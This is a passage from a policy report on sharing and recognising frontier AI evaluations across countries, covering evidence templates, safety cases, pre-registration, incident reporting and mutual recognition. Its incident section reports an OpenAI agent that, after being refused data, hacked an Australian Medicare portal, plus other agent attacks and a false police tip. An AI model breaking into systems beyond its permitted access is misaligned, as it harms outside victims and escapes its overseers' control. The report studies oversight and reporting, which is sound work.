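If each of the five asks for 40 fields, and 28 of those are common to all five, separate forms would require 200 entries (5 × 40). The template would require 88 (28 + 5 × 12), which is 56% fewer.

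These numbers are invented, and they overstate the work saved. The common fields are mostly facts that an evaluator can copy from a log, while an annex may need a lawyer. If a common field takes ten minutes and an annex field takes an hour, the total time falls by only 22%, from about 83 hours to 65. Much of the benefit is that five regulators get the same figures, and that a correction to the core reaches all of them.

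A regime with different concerns would benefit less. China's filing for public services is mostly about harmful content, so perhaps only eight of its 40 fields would match Heron's core. Adding China would then take 32 new entries, compared with 12 for a country that shares 28 fields with the core.

### Fields that resist merging

Some seemingly factual questions require a legal judgement. A template can usually put the facts behind that judgement in the core and the judgement in the annex.

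| Question | Why the answers differ | What the core can record |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk acceptable? | Governments tolerate different amounts of danger | Success rates and test conditions |
| Is the possible harm severe enough to count? | California looks for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident; the EU also considers fundamental rights and society as a whole | Estimated deaths, injuries, costs and people affected |
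| Which model is this? | The EU's Code can treat several versions as one model | The version tested, and a list of related versions |
| Was the evaluator independent? | The Code rules out financial, operational or management dependence; other frameworks can accept colleagues | Who employed, paid and supervised the evaluator |
| When was the release? | A model may reach the EU months after its first launch | Both dates |

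The developer paid Heron's laboratory, for example, but the fee was fixed and made up only 4% of the laboratory's income. One regulator might consider that independent enough while another might not. If the core contained only a tick-box for "independent", the evaluator would have to guess whose definition to use, and the second regulator would not learn about the payment.

Acceptable risk is the hardest of these to handle because the facts behind it are incomplete. Two regulators could agree that Heron succeeds in 30% of attempts and still disagree about how many criminals would try, how well real hospitals defend themselves and who should bear the burden of precautions. The core can list these assumptions but can't settle them.

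### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It supplies the reasoning missing from an evidence record, which only describes a test. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose reusable templates with three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The evidence is the data behind it, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For Heron, one such chain could be:

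- claim: criminals who use the public version will rarely break into a hospital
- argument: they will have to get past the same filters as the testers did
- evidence: with filters on, Heron succeeded in two of 40 attempts

Another government, worried about theft, could use the same record to test a different claim, that Heron would be of little use to someone who stole its weights. The 12 successes without filters are evidence against that claim. The developer would need another argument, perhaps that thieves couldn't get the weights, supported by security tests.

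Safety cases also need more upkeep for AI than for aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, that testers often have no known right answer to check results against, and that a company using someone else's model may not control its updates. Their templates therefore cover model updates and comparisons with existing systems. Lee and colleagues also describe software that would build a safety case, check it and store approved versions in a registry for several agencies.

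These ideas need testing on frontier models. The paper's case study is an AI system that helps a government judge bids for contracts, which poses very different risks from a model that can attack hospitals. The paper's categories of claims, arguments and evidence also overlap by design, which gives authors useful freedom. But two evaluators could label the same argument differently, which would make searches across countries less reliable.

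### Records that software can read

Regulators could compare records much faster if software could read them. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes "AI nutrition labels", structured files that accompany a model. Each file has a version number and follows a common format, so a program can check it for missing entries or compare it with an earlier version.

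The closest precedent they offer is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. A customer can check the list for a component with a known flaw without seeing the program's code. An evidence record could work similarly. If Heron's developer released version 3.3, a regulator's software could detect that the latest test covered 3.2 and request a new one.

The proposal's three core metrics are bias, energy use and the origin of training data. None of them measures dangerous capabilities, so a model could have an excellent label and still be able to break into a power grid. The file format is more useful for security and safety testing than the metrics, because governments could add a module for capability tests.

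Wasi and colleagues also draw on ISO/IEC 27001, which helped companies put the EU's data-protection law into practice. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information, while a label for AI must describe how a changeable model behaves. A program can confirm that Heron's elicitation field contains "two engineers for five days", but a person has to judge whether five days was enough.

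### Plans registered before the test

Even a complete record of one test can mislead if the evaluator ran several and reported only the most convenient. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 30%, and the developer tests it on five independent sets of 40 networks. The lowest of the five results would average about 22% by chance alone, so reporting only that result would understate the danger even if the developer described the test accurately.

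Pre-registration makes this harder. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the test, planning the project, collecting data, analysing the data and drawing conclusions. By the end of the third phase, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that records the date. The final report must explain any departures from the plan. If Heron's evaluator had registered one set of 40 networks and later reported another, a regulator could ask why.

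The protocol still lets evaluators change the plan when a pilot test or early data reveal a problem, provided they document the change. This matters for frontier models, which often do things nobody planned for. Publishing the plan could reveal a secret test, but the evaluator could instead deposit the plan with a national AI institute and publish only its date and digital fingerprint. Pre-registration can't improve a poor plan, and a developer could still run private trials before registering anything. An auditor with access to the developer's logs would be more likely to find those trials.

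All three forms can build on the same record. Pre-registration helps a reader trust the figures, a safety case explains what follows from them, and a machine-readable format makes them easier to search. If governments could add only one at first, pre-registration would be a good choice, because it takes few resources and addresses a problem that formatting can't fix.

### Where a common form could mislead

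Companies may learn to fill in the form instead of testing well. If regulators focus on the number of tokens per attempt, a developer can buy more tokens and spend less on skilled engineers. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage this. Random samples of the test records help, because a weak test is harder to pass off as thorough when an official can read what happened. The form should also have space for problems that no field covers. Neither measure helps much if nobody at the regulator has time to read the answers.

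A common template can also make different tests look comparable. A 30% success rate after five days of elicitation and a 30% rate after an hour would look the same in a regulator's spreadsheet, even though the second suggests a more capable model. Software that displays results should therefore always show the elicitation and safeguards beside them. Blank fields can also mislead, because a dash could mean "not tested", "not applicable" or "withheld", and an official might take any of these as a sign that no problem was found.

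The more useful a record is, the more it could help an attacker. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who need to know exactly how an attack worked so they can stop it. A template can mark which of these audiences may see each field. When an evaluator can't share a set of dangerous questions, ISED suggests describing how experts made and checked the set, perhaps with harmless examples.

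Local law affects what an evaluator can safely send. California exempts its confidential summaries of internal risks from public-records requests, according to a bill digest from Plural Policy, but another government might have to release the same information on request. The developer could enter each fact once, keep the full record, and send each government an extract with a list of omissions. This would also avoid creating a single international archive of ways to attack hospitals.

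The hardest question about timing is whether to agree on a template before scientists agree on the tests. The drug regulators mostly agreed on the tests first. A template that required a success rate for every entry would suit Heron's 40 attempts, but not a red team that spent a week finding one serious flaw, because the team would have no meaningful total to divide by. It might invent a total so that the software would accept the entry.

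Waiting also has a downside, because each government is already building its own form, and companies will organise their records around whichever forms come first. A sensible start would be to standardise the names and meanings of basic facts, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. Newer kinds of testing could have trial modules with a review date. A red team could then report one flaw, how long it took to find and the conditions that made it possible, and mark the success rate "not applicable".

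## Sharing incident reports and confidential results

Evidence records describe planned tests, but governments also need to hear about incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a public agency's website, and about test results that are too dangerous to publish. They often need this information from another country.

### What counts as an incident

| Framework | Events and deadlines for a first report | When the clock starts | Recipient |
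|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days. Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or theft of weights: 5 days. Death: 10 days. Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment: 15 days | When the developer learns that its model was involved | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
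| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe: 15 days. Imminent danger of death or serious injury: 24 hours | On discovery | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same events as in California: 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident | The state |
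| OECD common reporting framework | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment: no deadline | Never | Any body that adopts the framework |

The American definitions are the narrowest. An agent that hacks a company without hurting anyone would rarely meet them unless it caused at least $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the known cases of agents breaking out has clearly met the American definition.

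The EU's position is less settled than it appears in the table. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), lists harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, but not cyberattacks as such. The Code and the Commission's non-binding guidance both add cyberattacks.

The OECD's framework is a voluntary list of 29 criteria for describing an incident. The OECD's definitions are the broadest of the four because they include harm from developing AI as well as from using it. They also have a separate category, "hazard", for events that could plausibly have led to harm.

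### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament:

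| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
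| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the deadlines would have been:

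| Rule | Report due | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 15 August | No, because the law wasn't in force and nobody was hurt |
| EU Code | 17 August | Doubtful, because the agent was in an internal test and broke into a system outside the EU |
| California | 27 August | Probably not, because there was no injury or catastrophe, and the agent got past the portal's controls rather than OpenAI's |
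| OECD framework | No date | The event fits the definition of a hazard, but reporting is voluntary |

So no existing reporting duty would clearly have brought earlier notice. The EU's duty comes closest, but lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI reported July's attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and began investigating. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report that attack, but that the duty might not cover similar attacks in future. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes the broad view that the Act applies once a model leaves its test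 environment and affects the EU market. Even on that view, the Act probably wouldn't cover a breach of an Australian portal.

A report under any of these laws would also have gone to authorities outside Australia. Reports under the EU law go to Brussels. California's statute lets the state pass reports to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments. Australian law already makes operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks, and a British bill would require operators of essential services to do so within 24 hours. But under these rules the victim has to report, and the victim may not know about the attack. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

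### What a better duty would change

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to send the email. A 72-hour deadline could have cut the second period by 26 days, but only better monitoring can shorten the first. OpenAI has since begun monitoring training runs in real time, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Detection was also slow when one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia. Nobody noticed for 72 days, as a security executive recounts in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

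A simple answer to Kwon's reason for waiting is to allow an incomplete first report, as the EU's Code does. After the initial report, a company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Kwon now accepts that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

Fear of punishment can also delay a report. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That protection should cover penalties for breaking safety rules but not victims' claims for compensation, or companies could use reporting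 to avoid paying victims.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. One, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (actions that an AI system's users did not intend). The recommendations create no duty yet and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in national law.

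A duty to report all misaligned behaviour would cover the Medicare breach, but it could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, since agents often do unintended things. A better trigger would be any unauthorised action against an outside person or system, however small the damage. That would still produce many reports, given that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Each organisation knows mainly about its own case, but an authority that received all the reports could look for a pattern.

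The report should go both to the victim and to a national contact point staffed day and night. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute about the breach until nine days after the email, partly because officials had treated it as an ordinary, low-impact cyber problem.

### Turning incidents into tests

In October 1994, an ATR 72 airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after ice built up on its wings, killing all 68 people on board. The plane had flown through freezing drops larger than those manufacturers had to consider when certifying an aircraft. The accident exposed this omission, and in 2014 the American regulator added larger drops to the certification rules for some new aircraft.

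Ordinary tests are bad at finding rare behaviour, so AI evaluators need incident reports too. Suppose an agent hacks a website once in every 100,000 research tasks. A test with 200 such tasks would have a 0.2% chance of catching it. Evaluators who knew about the Medicare breach could build a copy of the portal, make it refuse the agent's requests for data, and count how often the agent breaks in. They could then run the same test on each new model.

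*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a loop in which evaluations produce claims about risk and incidents show where those claims were wrong. Under the EU's Code, companies should use incident information when they update their safety frameworks, but Christoph finds no system that connects incident data from across the industry to the evaluations.

Such a system would need three things that are now scarce. The first is reports of near misses, which are missed by laws that require reports only after a death or injury. The second is a common format that covers the same basic facts as an evidence record, plus what the agent did just before the incident, so that evaluators can rebuild the situation. The third is well-preserved evidence, which matters more for AI than for most software because a model may behave differently when an investigator repeats the same conditions. More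 than 400 people discussed AI incident response at a NIST workshop in May, and their recommendations included common formats and better preservation of evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The third is the number of similar runs that went well. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of runs, but ten breaches in a thousand attempts to get blocked data would be a far higher rate than ten in a billion.

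The International Network of national AI institutes could keep a library of incidents and ask one member to turn each important case into a test. The network would have to move much faster than aviation did, since a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

### Reasons for keeping results secret

Besides helping attackers, a published result could expose classified knowledge. Even the questions in a test about nuclear weapons could reveal what a government knows. Disclosure could also expose developers' trade secrets. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) explains that the dates and computing power of a training run could reveal a company's costs and release plans to competitors.

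These reasons vary in strength. Belfield points out that outsiders can often identify a large data centre's energy sources from satellite data, so keeping them secret protects less than it seems to. Governments can also have their own reasons for silence. Three days after Services Australia took its portal offline, its head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Staff were still checking the logs, so a short delay was reasonable, but the ministers involved also had an interest in choosing when the public found out.

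### Ways to share a confidential result

**Tiered disclosure** gives each audience a different amount of detail. In Belfield's example, a company tells the public whether its security meets its commitments, and tells trusted governments which of five security levels it has reached and what measures it uses. Under the companies' 2024 Seoul summit commitments, those trusted recipients include their "respective home governments". For most frontier developers that means the United States or China, so nearly every other country gets the details only if someone chooses to share more than the commitments require.

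**A summary with a stated confidence** gives the conclusion without the method. British intelligence analysts separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is, and evaluators could do the same. They might judge it likely that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, could break into a real hospital's network, but have low confidence in that judgement because the practice networks had no human defenders.

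**A secure reading room** lets visitors study a document without taking it away. In 2016, German members of parliament could read drafts of a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States in one, for up to two hours at a time and without copying the text. Test logs are much longer than treaties, so a room for evaluators would need a computer with search and analysis software.

**Information-security agreements** let governments exchange classified material. The EU and Britain signed one in 2020. Such agreements typically match the two sides' classification levels, require equal protection, and forbid the recipient to pass material on without the sender's consent. They don't automatically cover a developer's trade secrets, which a government may hold unclassified. The AI Act separately allows the Commission to exchange confidential information, including trade secrets, with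 foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately.

The consent rule can be dangerous in an emergency. If Britain sent France a classified result and French officials realised from it that hospitals in Senegal were at risk, they would have to ask Britain before warning anyone. The agreement could solve this by approving certain warnings in advance, such as those that name the affected software and explain how to protect it.

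### What a summary can prove

Suppose a government receives a one-page report that Heron broke into 12 of 40 practice networks. It can check the arithmetic, confirm that the evaluator is accredited, and compare the result with tests of similar models. If the report includes a digital fingerprint of the full record, the government can also confirm later that nobody has altered the record. But the fingerprint can't show whether the record was accurate in the first place.

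| What the government gets | What it can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | Arithmetic, the evaluator's credentials, consistency with other results | Elicitation, scoring and any excluded runs |
| A redacted record | Whether the method suits the question | The hidden parts, and whether the redactions were justified |
| Transcripts in a reading room | Scoring, and signs that the tools failed | Whether the evaluator ran other tests |
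| Results on tasks it chose itself | Whether the model can do those tasks | That the evaluator used the right model and reported honestly |

A few transcripts can add a lot to a summary if the recipient chooses them at random. If the evaluator had scored eight of Heron's 40 attempts wrongly, a visitor who read five random transcripts would have a 69% chance of seeing at least one of the errors, and one who read ten would have a 92% chance. The visitor would need enough expertise to recognise an error, which a country without an AI institute may not have.

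### Wide sharing or a small group

The main arguments for a small group are that it reduces the risk of leaks and encourages candour. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking a result in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with ten recipients and 64% with 50. Developers may also tell a few trusted institutes things they wouldn't tell 50 governments. A ministry without specialists could do little with a raw transcript, and storing it there would create another place it could be stolen from.

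But attacks aren't limited to countries in the group. Australia was not OpenAI's home government, and an agent could as easily have broken into a clinic in Kenya. Members of a small group also decide what everyone else learns, and may keep quiet about a flaw their own spies find useful. Countries outside the group couldn't tell whether silence meant there was no danger.

Governments can avoid much of this conflict by separating a warning from the method behind it. A hospital needs to know which software is at risk, how urgent the problem is and what to do, but it doesn't need the transcript. Governments can therefore send warnings to every affected country and limit full records to the few institutes that can check them. Some warnings will still reveal too much, since a skilled attacker may need only the name of a vulnerable program. In those cases, the group could give the software's maker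 a short, fixed time to repair it before sending the warning.

Countries without an institute would still have to trust the group's conclusions. They could depend on the group less by sharing a team of experts with their neighbours, and the team could visit reading rooms for all of them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is opening up the UK AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That would help a government understand a report, but the government would still be relying on an institute that answers to British ministers. A regional team could ask a second institute to examine the same transcripts, then publish whether the two institutes agreed without revealing what the transcripts contained.

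## Accepting another country's test results

A government accepts a foreign test only when it waives a requirement it could have imposed, such as repeating the test. If it still insists on running its own, it hasn't accepted the foreign test, even if it learned a lot from it.

### Four ways to use foreign work

Suppose a Japanese laboratory finds that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, breaks into 12 of 40 practice hospital networks. A Canadian regulator could use the result in four ways, from weakest to strongest:

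| Use of the foreign work | What Canada must trust | What Canada gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read it as information | Very little, because Canada can check anything important | Nothing except reading time |
| Accept the test data | The laboratory and its method | The right to demand a repeat of the test |
| Accept the certificate | Also the certifier's judgement that Heron meets a shared requirement | Its own judgement on that requirement |
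| Treat the Japanese regime as equivalent | Japan's laws, how well officials enforce them, and future changes to both | Most of its control over individual models |

If Canada accepts Japan's test data, it can still set its own threshold. Before Canada can accept a Japanese certificate, the two countries must agree on what it certifies. Under equivalence, Canada would let Heron in because Japan had done so, even if Japan's test differed from Canada's.

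The EU uses equivalence for personal data. Since 2019, European companies have been able to send such data to Japan without extra safeguards because the Commission judged Japanese protection adequate. But the EU's Court of Justice struck down two similar arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, that thousands of companies had each time relied on, largely because of American surveillance law.

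### Chemicals: accepting the data

A pesticide company spends about €21.5 million testing the health and environmental effects of one new active ingredient, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data so that companies don't have to repeat those tests for each country.

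A binding 1981 OECD decision requires every member country to accept safety data from any other member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines specify how to run a test, and the principles cover how a laboratory organises, records and reports its studies. Each country still makes its own regulatory decisions, so one can ban a pesticide that another allows, even if both relied on the same rat study.

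Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit to evaluate its inspection programme, so regulators check one another's inspectors instead of every foreign laboratory. A regulator with good reason can also ask about a particular laboratory, and companies can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study. Seven countries outside the OECD have joined fully: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

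*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimated that the OECD's chemicals programme saves more than €309 million a year after costs. The programme costs governments, other participants and the OECD about €8 million a year. About two-thirds of the gross savings come from pesticide tests that companies don't have to repeat. The programme also spares about 32,700 laboratory animals.

These savings depend on how much test data a second country would reject without the programme. Based on industry surveys, the OECD assumed 30% for industrial chemicals and 35% for new pesticides and biocides, such as disinfectants. If the true rates were half as high, the net saving would be roughly €150 million, still many times the cost. The OECD's estimate has risen from €177 million in 2010, but almost half of the increase comes from counting biocides for the first time.

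### IT security: accepting the certificate

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate that more than 30 countries recognise, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of how these evaluations fail.

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement don't all need the same expertise. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counted 31 members in March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to the arrangement's *News and Events*. Before a country can issue certificates, experienced certifiers from other members check its work. The arrangement's 2004 procedures include a review of the national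 body's documents and a two-week visit. A similar arrangement for AI could admit countries that have no AI institute.

Countries recognise each other's certificates only up to a certain evaluation level, on a scale from 1 to 7 with deeper scrutiny at each level. Viou (2026) explains that the worldwide arrangement generally recognises certificates up to level 2, while an older European agreement typically went up to level 4, and higher for products such as smart cards. A certificate above the limit still counts up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, guidance from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency. A German level 5 certificate might therefore count as level 2 in Japan.

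This matters most for smart cards. About a third of all certificates are for smart cards, and 97% of those are at level 4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). The worldwide limit was level 4 until 2014, when the members lowered it for products that don't follow a jointly written set of requirements. Countries can therefore become less willing to rely on one another, even after years of doing so.

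A laboratory's mistakes also affect every country that accepts the resulting certificate. *SoK* lists three serious vulnerabilities that researchers found in products certified at high levels. One of them, ROCA, made it possible to work out some chips' secret keys, and because of it Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates of about 760,000 identity cards in 2017.

Smaller differences between countries also weaken the arrangement. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), 45.9% of survey participants agreed that the countries where they sell products don't recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates well enough. According to the study, the United States lists a certified product for two years, while other countries list it for five.

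Reforms to national schemes can also complicate the acceptance of other countries' certificates. The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a single European one, which has allowed new certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Swedish certifier FMV says that national bodies in the EU could not issue new certificates after 27 February 2026, and that private certifiers would take over. The worldwide arrangement relies on governments to issue or supervise certificates, so its members had to write new procedures before private European certifiers could use its mark.

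### Medical devices: one audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer have one audit of its factory and management instead of several. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States are full members. The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, an international quality standard, and against the requirements of each country where it sells.

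The five regulators jointly assess the auditing firms and watch some of their audits. Auditors grade each problem on a common scale from 1 to 5 and must alert the regulators within five working days of finding a severe one. A manufacturer can't easily hide a bad audit by sending it only to the most lenient country.

Each regulator decides how to use the report. Canada has required an audit under the programme for most devices since 2019. The United States accepts the report in place of its routine inspections, but keeps the right to inspect when it suspects a problem. No regulator has to approve a device because another did. A similar audit could check whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework, though it wouldn't measure what the developer's models can do.

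### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

In May 1998, the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six product areas. In most of them, each side kept its own rules. A German laboratory could test a telephone against American requirements, and the American regulator would accept the result. The arrangement worked for telecommunications equipment and for electromagnetic interference tests, where laboratories on both sides could measure the same physical quantities.

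The agreement failed for electrical safety because OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, was legally responsible for approving the laboratories and insisted on assessing the European ones itself. The EU suspended that part in 2003. The part on medical devices never became fully operational.

Under the part on medicines, the American drug regulator, the FDA, was to decide whether each EU country's factory inspections were equivalent to its own. The two sides gave themselves three years to build confidence, which wasn't enough. A 2012 American law then made it easier for the FDA to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its staff observed European inspectors auditing one another. A revised agreement took effect in November 2017 with eight EU countries. By July 2019 the FDA had accepted all 28, more than 20 years after the original agreement was signed.

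Trade officials negotiated the agreement, but OSHA and the FDA would have had to answer for an electrical fire or a contaminated drug. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if foreign ministries promised to accept another country's evaluations but the institutes and regulators that would have to use them didn't support the promise.

### Lessons from four other technologies

Recognition is only one way to connect different countries' systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Canadian AI research centre CEIMIA, looks for lessons in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web.

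In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. The Commission had no validated method for measuring the particles, so laboratories could classify the same material differently. The EU project NanoDefine, with 29 partners in 11 countries, compared more than 40 measurement techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures and built software to help users choose among the techniques. When the Commission revised its definition in 2022, the project's tools could be adapted. Faveri and colleagues conclude that definitions and measurements should come early because adding them later costs more. A law that restricts models with "dangerous cyber ability" before anyone can measure that ability would repeat the Commission's mistake.

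The EU's 2007 INSPIRE directive shows what can go wrong when a measurement standard is too rigid. It required member states to publish environmental maps and data in compatible formats. By 2023 more than 95% of the required datasets were accessible, which helped countries along the Rhine model floods together. But a 2022 evaluation found that 35% of the datasets on rivers and other waters were out of date. The technical rules suited fixed datasets, so the Netherlands had to build costly connections for live air-quality readings. Greece and Italy kept separate systems for domestic use. A government could similarly send foreign regulators a well-ordered evidence record while basing its own decisions on other evidence.

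Faveri and colleagues conclude from the history of telecommunications that cooperation needs verification as well as goodwill. Twenty countries agreed on common telegraph standards in 1865, and within a decade direct lines connected Europe's main economic centres. But in 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea cables. A century later, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance damaged trust in the internet, and engineers turned to "zero-trust" designs that check every user and device repeatedly. For AI, a government might accept an ally's test results but still repeat a few randomly chosen tests.

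The web began with a small technical core that anyone could adopt. The internet's protocols beat a more formal international rival partly because the American government used them in its own networks and purchases. Governments still set different policies despite sharing these protocols, and later blocked content and split parts of the network. Faveri and colleagues conclude that engineers and regulators should stay in contact so that officials don't damage a shared technical system to solve a problem elsewhere.

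These cases are better guides to building common measurements than to accepting foreign safety decisions. Connecting two telegraph networks doesn't require one government to let the other judge a dangerous product. Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose European and North American cases, so they may have missed useful models from elsewhere.

### How frontier testing compares

The precedents suggest five conditions for recognition. Frontier AI testing meets them unevenly:

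| Condition | Example from the precedents | Frontier AI testing in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable test | OECD test guidelines | Joint guidance for automated tests, but not yet for agents or human uplift studies | Partly met |
| Competent laboratories | Inspections for Good Laboratory Practice | Several skilled institutes and firms, but no settled way to prove competence in frontier testing | Partly met |
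| Peer review | Two-week visits before a country can issue Common Criteria certificates | Joint tests compare results, but institutes don't routinely inspect one another | Mostly unmet |
| Similar aims | Agreement on the measurements needed to judge a chemical | Broad agreement on weapons and cyberattacks, but conflict over political speech | Depends on the risk |
| A right to refuse | American inspections of medical devices when officials suspect a problem | Governments can already refuse, but have no common procedure | Easy to meet |

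The model also has to stay unchanged long enough for the result to be used. *SoK* warns that Common Criteria evaluations work poorly for AI components and products that change continuously, because each evaluation covers a fixed configuration at one point in time. According to *Chain of trust*, German and Dutch certifiers require a new evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in some chains of connected products. That interval would be too long for a frontier model. An agreement on AI should tie each result to a model version and specify which changes end recognition.

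Governments could start by accepting data from each other's automated tests of cyber or biological knowledge. They broadly agree on these dangers, the institutes have common guidance, and each country could keep its own threshold. For now, they should treat each other's tests of agents only as information, since small differences in tools and effort can change the results. They should not accept each other's certificates until they have agreed on a requirement and repeatedly reached the same verdict on the same model.

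An agreement between France and Germany offers a way to make the effort spent on evaluations more comparable. It recognises security certificates based on evaluations of fixed length, and the text published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI commits both sides to a comparable level of assurance. Two AI institutes could similarly give each evaluation 20 days of expert work. The experts might still differ in skill, but the institutes would avoid treating a low score after an afternoon of testing as equivalent to one after a month.

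The financial case for accepting another country's test results is weaker for frontier AI than for chemicals, because there are far fewer models to test. The scarce resources are skilled evaluators and access to models without safeguards. If ten governments accept one good test, nine fewer institutes need that access. But errors in a single test may go unnoticed, so governments should ask a second institute to repeat the tests behind the most important results.

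### What exists for AI today

Ten countries that recognised one another in pairs would need 45 agreements, because

n(n − 1) / 2 = 10 × 9 / 2 = 45.

An eleventh country would need ten more bilateral agreements. One multilateral agreement could cover all the countries, but every member would have to accept the same terms. The Common Criteria agreement had 31 members in 2021, which would otherwise have needed up to 465 bilateral agreements. Two countries with similar tests could sign an agreement first and let others join once they pass a peer check.

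Accreditation bodies already have multilateral arrangements under which they regularly evaluate one another's work and treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. If a Japanese body accredits a laboratory for a particular test, a British body should accept that the laboratory is competent to run it. For many years ILAC ran the arrangement for laboratories and inspectors, and the IAF ran the one for certifiers. The two merged in January 2026 into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

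These arrangements bind accreditation bodies but not regulators, so a regulator can still reject the laboratory's report. They could help an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gain acceptance abroad, but that certificate covers how a company manages AI, not what Heron can do.

National AI institutes have looser agreements. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 on developing common methods and carrying out at least one joint test. Britain and Singapore agreed to cooperate that November. Staff from the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly, rather than just exchanging finished reports. But neither government promised to accept the other's tests in place of its own.

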